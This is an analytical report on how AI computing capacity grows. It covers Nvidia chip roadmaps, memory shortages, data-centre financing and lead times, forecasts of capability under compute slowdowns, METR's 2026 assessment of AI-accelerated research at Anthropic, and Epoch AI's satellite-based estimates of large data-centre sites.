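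A single developer can still see a sharper jump than the world does if it fills a new site with new chips all at once. But the largest clusters often contain more than one type of chip. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus, the biggest system in Pilz and colleagues' data, had 200,000 chips, about 150,000 of them H100s and 50,000 H200s.

Total computing capacity grows even more smoothly because other suppliers release chips at different times. Google announced Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, in May 2024 and made it generally available to cloud customers that December. It announced Trillium's successor, Ironwood, in April 2025 and made it generally available that November. Amazon announced Trainium2 in November 2023 and made it generally available in December 2024, and Trainium3 became generally available a year later. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so new hardware can reach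 it at several points in a year.

AMD has also released a new data-centre GPU every year since 2023. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, its 2025 model was 12 per cent faster than Nvidia's B300 at 16-bit precision but drew 27 per cent more power. Buyers have alternatives of similar speed, but Nvidia's software remains better supported.

### The size of a linked group

The number of chips that can exchange data at full speed changes in steps. Nvidia connects GPUs within a server or rack using NVLink, and connects racks to one another over a much slower, ordinary network. According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU has 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, almost seven times its 0.45 TB/s to the outside network.

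| System | GPUs in one linked group | Combined memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB |
| B200 rack | 72 | 13.8 TB |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Rubin Ultra rack (planned, 2027) | 144 | About 144 TB |
| Feynman, several racks (planned, 2028) | Up to 1,152 | – |

Nvidia's rack names can mislead. Nvidia for a time called the Rubin rack NVL144 because it counted two dies in each of 72 packages, but Rubin's linked group is no larger than Blackwell's. The 144 in Kyber, the new rack design for Rubin Ultra, is a count of whole packages.

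The size of the NVLink group matters most for mixture-of-experts models, a design common among the largest models. Many layers in such a model contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Because the experts sit on different chips, at each of these layers a token's data must travel to the chips with its chosen experts and back before the next layer can start. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, points out that this traffic runs faster and more evenly if it stays within the group.

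Memory roughly limits the size of the model that a server or rack can hold. At 8 bits, each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes one byte, so a trillion-parameter model needs 1 TB. That is too much for an eight-GPU H100 server but only 7 per cent of a B200 rack's memory, which leaves room for the working memory of many users' conversations. A ten-trillion-parameter model would fill most of a B200 rack, about half of a Rubin rack and 7 per cent of the planned Rubin Ultra rack.

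A developer can exceed these limits at a higher cost by splitting a model across several groups and accepting that chips will spend more time waiting for data. Training already works this way, because it needs several times as much memory per parameter as serving does and uses thousands of chips at once. The Megatron Core benchmarks suggest that larger groups helped training only modestly. Blackwell showed a threefold gain over the H100, and peak speed alone accounts for a factor of about 2.5. Larger groups, faster memory and better software together account for the remaining factor of 1.2.

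Google could already spread a large model over thousands of linked chips before Blackwell. It has long linked its TPUs in much larger groups, with up to 4,096 chips in the fourth generation and 9,216 in Ironwood. Each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, so data may have to pass through several chips to reach its destination.

### Models tied to a generation

In cases where the hardware is known or reported, the timing of releases only loosely fits the idea that chip generations drive the frontier, which would mean that the largest models appear soon after new chips. GPT-4 reportedly trained on A100s, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. OpenAI has said that the training finished in August 2022, 27 months after the A100 began shipping. Grok 3 trained on H100s and came out in February 2025, 28 months after the first H100 deliveries. OpenAI said that it designed GPT-5.3-Codex for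 Blackwell racks and trained it with them. The model came out in February 2026, roughly a year after Blackwell reached customers in volume.

The lag may be getting shorter, but three cases are too few to establish it. They could also simply reflect developers using whatever good chips they have in quantity when a run begins. The test on 95 past runs, in which the GPUs were two and a half years old on average, is also consistent with this.

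Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 3 gives a better idea of how much a chip generation adds to the size of a training run. Grok 3 used 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 did use A100s, the newer chip accounts for a factor of 3.2 in that increase. The two runs were about equally long, so the remaining factor of about five came from using more chips and using them better. On a logarithmic scale, the new generation supplied about two fifths of the growth.

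In its launch announcement for Rubin, Nvidia named Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI among the labs looking to the chip to train larger models. This is Nvidia's account of its customers' plans. A training run of three to five months that began on the first Rubin racks in autumn 2026 would finish in early 2027.

### The roadmap's test in 2026

Rubin arrived on schedule. Nvidia's June 2024 roadmap put it in 2026, and in March 2025 the company narrowed this to the second half of the year. Nvidia reported that the 72-GPU Rubin rack had shipped by 17 November 2026. It had therefore announced the right year about two years ahead and the right half-year more than a year ahead. This is good evidence that outsiders can predict when a generation will arrive.

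Performance was harder to predict. Nvidia's early plan gave each Rubin GPU 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the company raised this to 22 TB/s at the launch in January 2026. Nvidia's product page still listed 22 TB/s on 16 August, according to Spheron, a cloud company. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had quietly edited the specifications. The page now lists 19.2 TB/s.

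PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (in Hungarian) compared Nvidia's old and new official figures for Vera Rubin. Memory bandwidth fell by 12.7 per cent and NVLink bandwidth by 16.7 per cent, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The smaller eight-GPU system lost 26 per cent of its memory bandwidth and some of its memory. The 72-GPU rack kept its memory capacity and computing speed, and its connection to the outside network became slightly faster.

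The reduction could fairly be called either a broken promise or an ordinary final adjustment. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) (in Russian) treated the new numbers as final specifications replacing preliminary ones, and CUDO Compute had warned that early memory might miss the 22 TB/s target. The final memory bandwidth is still almost 50% higher than in the early plan and 2.4 times that of the B200.

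The bandwidth cut does not change Rubin's count in H100-equivalents, but a training run that often waits for memory or for other chips will achieve a smaller share of peak speed than January's figures implied. On its page, Nvidia still projects that Rubin can train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, the same ratio it announced before the cut. Even at 8 bits, Rubin's raw speed is only about 3.5 times Blackwell's, so the projection depends on gains from other parts of the system, and bandwidth is one of the most likely sources.

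Rubin Ultra will be a harder test because it comes with both a new rack and a new package. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reported in March that Nvidia planned 1 TB of memory per GPU and 144 GPUs per Kyber rack. Later reports claimed that Kyber would be late and that Nvidia was preparing versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory, which is in short supply. Nvidia denied the delay, and in November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said "our roadmap is on track".

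Deliveries in 2027 will settle the dispute. If Kyber is late, that would mainly delay the larger group of linked GPUs, since Rubin Ultra's dies are no faster than Rubin's. Less memory would have a limited effect, because a 144-GPU rack with half the planned amount would still hold 72 TB, about three and a half times as much as a Rubin rack does now.

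## Lead-time estimates tested against orders, prices and shortages

Nvidia's roadmap shows when new chips should go on sale, but how soon a particular developer can have them running depends mostly on how many it wants. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that larger purchases take longer to fulfil, and that growth in computing power would soon slow as a result. Evidence from 2026 on orders, deliveries and loans provides a first test of their argument.

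### A year for every tenfold increase

Edelman and Ho asked what a developer would have to do to get each amount of computing power, and how long that usually takes.

| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
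| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cloud customer can reserve hundreds of chips within days. Buying tens of thousands means negotiating and then waiting for delivery. Meta once waited six months for 10,000 A100s. A chipmaker expanding a factory needs machines, largely from ASML, that take 12 to 18 months to arrive and more time to install and tune. A new factory takes about three years to build, not counting the time to get permits.

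The wait rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold steps. This is the basis of Edelman and Ho's rule that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. The rule is rough. For example, xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, when a typical project of that size would have taken one to two years. The factory rows also differ from the others because no AI developer builds its own leading-edge factory. TSMC builds for all its customers at once and can start before any of them has placed an order.

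A long lead time does not slow growth by itself. A developer that orders chips every year for delivery two years later still gets new chips every year. For growth to slow, the wait must keep getting longer, or something must stop the developer from ordering ahead. Edelman and Ho thought investors would stop it, because the sums are enormous and the returns uncertain. Investors would pay for one step, wait to see whether the resulting models earned money, and only then pay for the next. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

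OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Edelman and Ho assumed this was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but they expected lengthening lead times to delay it until around 2035.

The five-year delay comes from adding up many waits, so it can be this long even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one, so each 2.2-fold step makes the next about four months longer. If the first step takes 12 months, the next four take 16, 20, 24 and 28 months. Reaching $1 trillion takes five and a third steps, or a little over nine years, instead of the just over five years it would take if every step took 12 months. Starting in mid-2025, spending would reach $1 trillion in late 2034.

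The result depends heavily on the extra wait assumed for each tenfold increase. In their closing caveats, Edelman and Ho put that wait at eight months rather than a year, and said that four months was plausible. By the same arithmetic, an eight-month wait reduces the total delay from four years to less than three, and a four-month wait reduces it to about 16 months.

Edelman and Ho expected that, despite the slowdown, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the chips they had.

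### Memory sold years ahead

The clearest evidence of long waits in 2026 comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The company had already signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), 14 customers held such agreements, up from ten a quarter earlier, and customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could ship. The claim that it has sold everything through 2029 is slightly overstated, because it counts deals still under negotiation.

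Samsung's position was similar. It had sold all its HBM for 2027 and customers were asking for more, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (in Korean). Ten large customers had signed long-term memory contracts and another ten were negotiating. Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity in 2030. It expects supply to stay tight in 2028, partly because new factories take time to build and equip. The next two generations of HBM also use larger dies and need more wiring steps, which will limit output.

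These dates fit Edelman and Ho's estimates fairly well. If it takes two years to upgrade a chip factory and four or five to build one, a shortage in 2026 should end between 2028 and 2031. But the memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one are more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix kept about 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter. Investors were less sure the shortage would last, and Ganglani reported that SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year on fears that AI spending would slow.

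High profits also give suppliers a reason to expand. SK Hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025. Buyers can adapt to a shortage by accepting slower parts. Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth, which Nexithon Technologies interpreted as a way to let more of the available memory qualify.

More memory alone would not be enough, because each stack also needs a processor die and a place on a packaging line. Samsung expected demand for its manufacturing processes at 8 nanometres and below to exceed what its factories could make. This is only indirect evidence about AI accelerators, since TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones, but it suggests that a customer TSMC turned away would have had trouble finding room at Samsung. Samsung was still installing machines at its new factory in Taylor, Texas.

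### Who gets the scarce supply

Industry sources cited in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) said that by early August 2026 memory makers had finished much of the negotiation over who would get their 2027 output. Orders placed in one year therefore largely determine who can expand in the next. A chip maker that decided in autumn 2026 to double its 2027 production would have been too late to get most of the memory it needed.

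AI developers are further down the queue than these contracts suggest. SK Hynix sells HBM to Nvidia, which sells accelerators to the cloud companies that rent them to developers. Each seller has to choose between customers when supply is short. Samsung reported that existing customers had asked for more extensions and larger volumes than it had expected, and that it had little left to sell them. A newcomer would have to compete with customers who already have contracts.

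A developer in a race therefore can't decide in December to have ten times as many chips by the following summer, however much money it has. It could still increase its training compute by outbidding another customer for capacity, or by moving chips it already runs from other work to training. The developers that can expand a lot in 2027 are mainly those that made large commitments in 2025 and 2026. Advance ordering thus lets some developers grow faster than others, which is evidence against the idea that all developers expand at the same pace, but it also makes surprises less likely.

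Committing early is also risky. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will use, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave. Anthropic bought too little, and in April its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up with demand.

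### Whether investors wait

Anthropic's expansion is also evidence against the idea that investors wait for returns. In November 2025 the company announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the build-out. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualised revenue surged to more than $47 billion by May.

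Most of the money, $34.5 billion, is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and the lenders can claim the racks if the payments stop. Broadcom, which makes money from every TPU sold, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection.

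The largest protected portion pays 5.75 per cent interest and the unprotected portion 8.5 per cent. Broadcom's promise is worth at most this 2.75-point gap to a lender, because part of the gap reflects that protected lenders also get repaid first. A further $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, which Anthropic will use through Fluidstack, a data-centre operator. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

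Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic didn't need $50 billion of its own, and other developers could use the same arrangement. Broadcom and its partners want to extend it to more than 20 gigawatts of systems by the end of 2028, for several developers including OpenAI. At $50 billion per gigawatt, an upper estimate from Nvidia's Jensen Huang reported by The Information, 20 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion. That would match the cost of the cluster Edelman and Ho expected around 2035, but these systems are only planned, and several developers would share them.

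The Information's article says instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. It introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out GPUs and have to borrow heavily to buy them. That may well be true of such companies without being true of Anthropic. But the largest buyers are also using up their own cash. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to its *AI data centers*. Further growth at that rate would have to rely more on borrowing or reserves.

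Anthropic is only one company, its revenue growth was exceptional, and its lenders relied heavily on two large suppliers. A developer without such backers would probably pay more or borrow less, so suppliers can also influence who expands through the financial support they provide. The evidence therefore weakens the second half of Edelman and Ho's argument at a scale of about $50 billion. It is less informative about a single developer spending $1 trillion, because the backers might not be large enough to absorb a loss at that scale.

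### From order to operation

The TPU deal also shows roughly how long a large order takes. Racks were arriving by August 2026, about nine months after Anthropic announced its plans. Lenders will release the $34.5 billion in around 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and should have released about $24 billion by summer 2027. The last racks are therefore due nearly two years after the announcement. That is close to Edelman and Ho's range of two to three years for a project of this size, though Anthropic will have some of its chips much sooner.

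The staging somewhat resembles investors paying in steps, except that each payment depends on a delivery of hardware rather than on evidence that the previous delivery made money.

Chips also take time to go from the factory into use. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million were running. If cumulative sales were tripling every year, they had passed 16 million about two and a half months earlier and 12 million about five and a half months earlier. The average lag from sale to operation would then be between two and a half and five and a half months. It would be shorter if some of the chips that weren't running had broken down or been retired.

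A lag of a few months is much shorter than the wait for memory or a new building, but it still limits how quickly a last-minute purchase can increase training. A developer that secured 100,000 chips today might not be able to train on all of them until the spring.

### Growth so far

Edelman and Ho's forecast covered spending by a single developer, so comparing it with the world's stock of chips requires some care. With hardware performance per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year, spending that grows 2.2-fold a year increases computing power almost threefold. In the arithmetic above, spending growth slows to about 1.8-fold in the second year, which would reduce the growth of computing power to roughly 2.4-fold.

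Measured growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year over the long run, doubling every seven months. The capacity of the largest single site has grown at the same rate since August 2024. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, rather than 2.2-fold.

The only sign of a slowdown is a November 2026 finding that the world's 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether this was the start of the slowdown Edelman and Ho predicted or a temporary dip because Rubin, which has much faster 8-bit arithmetic, had only begun to ship.

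Most of the delay Edelman and Ho forecast would come after 2027, so their forecast hasn't failed. Lead times for memory do look about as long as they thought. Unlike in the forecast, developers and their lenders have been willing to order far ahead, so growth can continue despite long waits. If lenders lose confidence, the same long contracts could leave developers paying for chips they no longer want, and new orders would fall sharply.

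### What slower hardware growth does to capability

A hardware slowdown matters for the race only if it also slows improvement in the models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large this effect would be. It measures capability by the 50 per cent time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. This is the time a person needs for software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

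Compute contributes to progress in two ways in their model. Developers use some of it to train larger models, and some to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute, E the compute for experiments and A the quality of the algorithms. The time horizon depends on A and C multiplied together:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, but good ideas get harder to find. A developer that ran the same number of experiments every year would make slower and slower progress. To keep A growing steadily, E has to keep growing too, and after a while the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio, r:

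growth of A = r × growth of E

Putting the two together gives:

growth of Y = e × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

Here e measures how strongly the time horizon responds to more training compute. If training and experiments both grow in line with total research compute, the right-hand side is proportional to the growth rate of that total, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving threefold growth a year gives about 1.7-fold growth a year.

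The argument requires e to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues inferred that it does because OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had both grown at steady rates, which would be a strange coincidence if e were changing. They also checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. They estimated e at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, they tested only two families, and the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

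The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. Compute growth continues at about the old rate until around 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. For a model that completes them 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models are further from 80 per cent reliability, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

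If e falls as models get larger, AI reaches 50 per cent reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, and halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent.

These results depend on the scenario's assumptions, and Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario primarily illustrative. Its spending path is already somewhat out of date. More importantly, the basic model treats experiments as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more hardware.

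The steady trend they relied on has also changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable part of compute spending. If that is right, the faster pace came partly from reinforcement learning, which could grow quickly only while it was a small part of that spending. Hardware would matter more again as this source of growth ran out.

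### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) posed a more serious challenge. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI help with the research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

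The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to track capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Progress at Anthropic probably sped up, but the size of the change is much less certain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

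Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger speed-up in research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve at perhaps two to three times the old rate. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also means that new ideas get harder to find sooner, so Cotra put the figure at roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

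Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers allows a rough estimate of how this could affect their forecast. If training and experimental compute each tripled every year and their growth rate then halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about two fifths, using the paper's estimates and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Effective research labour would have to grow fivefold a year to offset that. If AI made researchers ten times as productive over two years, their productivity would grow a little over threefold a year, and hiring would bring the total to about fivefold.

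This calculation is rough, and AI help would have to keep growing at that rate every year to offset the slowdown. It also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of experiments, and vice versa. But researchers with a hundred good ideas and only enough chips to test ten of them can't work much faster by having more ideas. AI systems that do research also run on accelerators, so a chip shortage would limit their numbers.

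Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR had overstated AI's contribution to the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also contribute to the speed-up. Tadepalli modelled software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, doubling both inputs doubles software progress, while doubling it with labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. METR's finding that training compute does not explain the speed-up doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli's argument concerns compute used for experiments.

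The effect of lead times depends on who is right. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow software progress considerably, even at a company with very capable AI researchers. If METR's 80 per cent is right, software could make up for more of a hardware slowdown than Whitfill and colleagues allowed. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR treated a shortage of chips.

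Anthropic also had not faced the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled. Its compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year, so the acceleration doesn't show how fast its researchers could have progressed if deliveries had stopped growing.

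## Satellite and permit records of how large sites grow

Orders and loan agreements are mostly private, but a data centre with hundreds of thousands of accelerators is hard to hide. In November 2025 Epoch AI opened a public database of the largest sites, compiled from satellite images, permits and company statements. Comparing its early forecasts with its later records is a fairly direct test of whether outsiders can predict jumps in computing power.

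### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Epoch AI's analysts find most sites through news reports, company announcements and permits. They sometimes search satellite images by eye. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. According to Epoch AI, the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

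Cooling is the best guide to size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To get a site's total power, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model puts their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implies.

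Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power usually requires a guess about its chips. The analysts assume that a site contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. They divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, then convert the chip count to H100e. The estimates are much firmer for the few companies that have disclosed their chips. For example, Crusoe, the builder at Abilene, reported 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, or about 127,000 H100e.

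Satellite images show when a building has a roof but not when its chips start running, so Epoch AI assumes by default that the chips start 150 days after the roof is in place. This lag allows for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI waits for evidence of it before counting the chips as running.

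The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two, because the same equipment can run at different fan speeds. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

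Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent. The estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so its list of record holders should be more complete than its overall coverage, at least in the United States.

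### From cleared land to a gigawatt

The table shows how long six large sites took, using dates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*. The dates in the last column are based on an assumed total power of 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, except at Abilene, where Epoch AI has a separate estimate for each building.

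| Site | Land clearing began | First chips in operation | Forecast for 1 GW, made in November 2025 | 1 GW in later records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | February 2026 | June 2026 (16 months) |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | January 2026 | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | July 2026 | November 2026 (29 months) |
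| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 (30 months) | March 2026 | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | – | Expected in 2027 or 2028 |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 (42 months) | May 2026 | Expected in 2027 |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing to 1 GW. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built Colossus 2 much faster. It started with an existing building and put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Prometheus looks slowest partly because work on its first buildings began before the AI investment boom.

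The durations also depend on the starting point used. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts from the start of vertical construction and gets 12 months for the first two buildings at Abilene, the fastest Cleanview had measured. Counting from land clearing gives 16 months for the first building.

All five forecasts of when a site would reach 1 GW were too early. New Carlisle reached it about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene about four months late. Prometheus was still short of 1 GW at the start of December 2026. Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, is complete at 636 MW of IT power, or less than 900 MW in total. Epoch AI had expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and it opened in April. Adding a few months to each forecast would have given reasonably good estimates for four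 of the six sites.

### A record that rises in steps

In June 2026 Epoch AI used the database to trace the record for the largest single site since the first Colossus cluster opened.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
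| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |

The record grew 7.6-fold in about 21 months, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year by fitting an exponential curve to only about ten uncertain data points. When it varied those points at random within their likely errors, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

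A site's recorded capacity rises when a group of buildings opens. New Carlisle's first seven buildings started operating together, four more followed in December 2025, and another five in March 2026. The real increases are less abrupt than the table shows, because racks are installed in a building gradually. The first racks reached Abilene in June 2025, but the first building was not fully operational until late September.

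Epoch AI has since withdrawn both of Prometheus's records. Part of the site is large weatherproof tents, and by May 2026 several looked structurally complete from above. But construction continued around them and at the gas plant next door, so Epoch AI later concluded that they were not yet operating and cut its estimate for that month from about 760,000 H100e to 419,000. Infrared drone video showed that some tents were operating on 31 August. The roof vents of four of the six tents beside the gas plant were hot, and the plant's turbines were running at about 69 per cent of their capacity.

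Company statements have also led to corrections. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings at Abilene as operational. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was running there, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. Both errors came from counting finished buildings as operational.

These corrections barely change the long-run growth rate. By early December 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the current record holder, at 1.475 million H100e. That is nearly 15 times the record 27 months earlier, in September 2024, and again implies a doubling every seven months.

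### The gap and jump forecast for 2027

The June 2026 analysis also projected the record into 2028. In that projection, Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 and remain the largest site for 15 months. In October 2027 a site at Goodnight in Texas, probably Google's, would reach 2.0 million. Six weeks later a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data-centre company QTS, would reach 3.5 million. The record would therefore more than triple in about six weeks, after 15 months without growth.

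The next table compares the forecast with newer entries in the database and with the fitted trend, which starts at 93,000 H100e in August 2024 and continues to grow 3.3-fold a year.

| Site | Forecast in June 2026 | Trend on that date | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million, July 2026 | 0.9 million | 1.1 million, June 2026 |
| Goodnight | 2.0 million, October 2027 | 3.9 million | 2.0 million, October 2027 (as of July 2026) |
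| Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million, November 2027 | 4.6 million | 2.25 million, November 2027 |
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million, January 2028 | 5.3 million | 2.8 million, December 2028 |

Under the June forecast, the record would have started a little above the trend, fallen to less than a third of it by September 2027, and then recovered to about three quarters of the trend. Epoch AI described this as a return to the trend.

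Epoch AI now dates the first step to mid-June, about two weeks earlier than forecast. This was an easy test because the forecast was only three weeks old and SpaceX had described the planned expansion in its filing for a stock-market listing.

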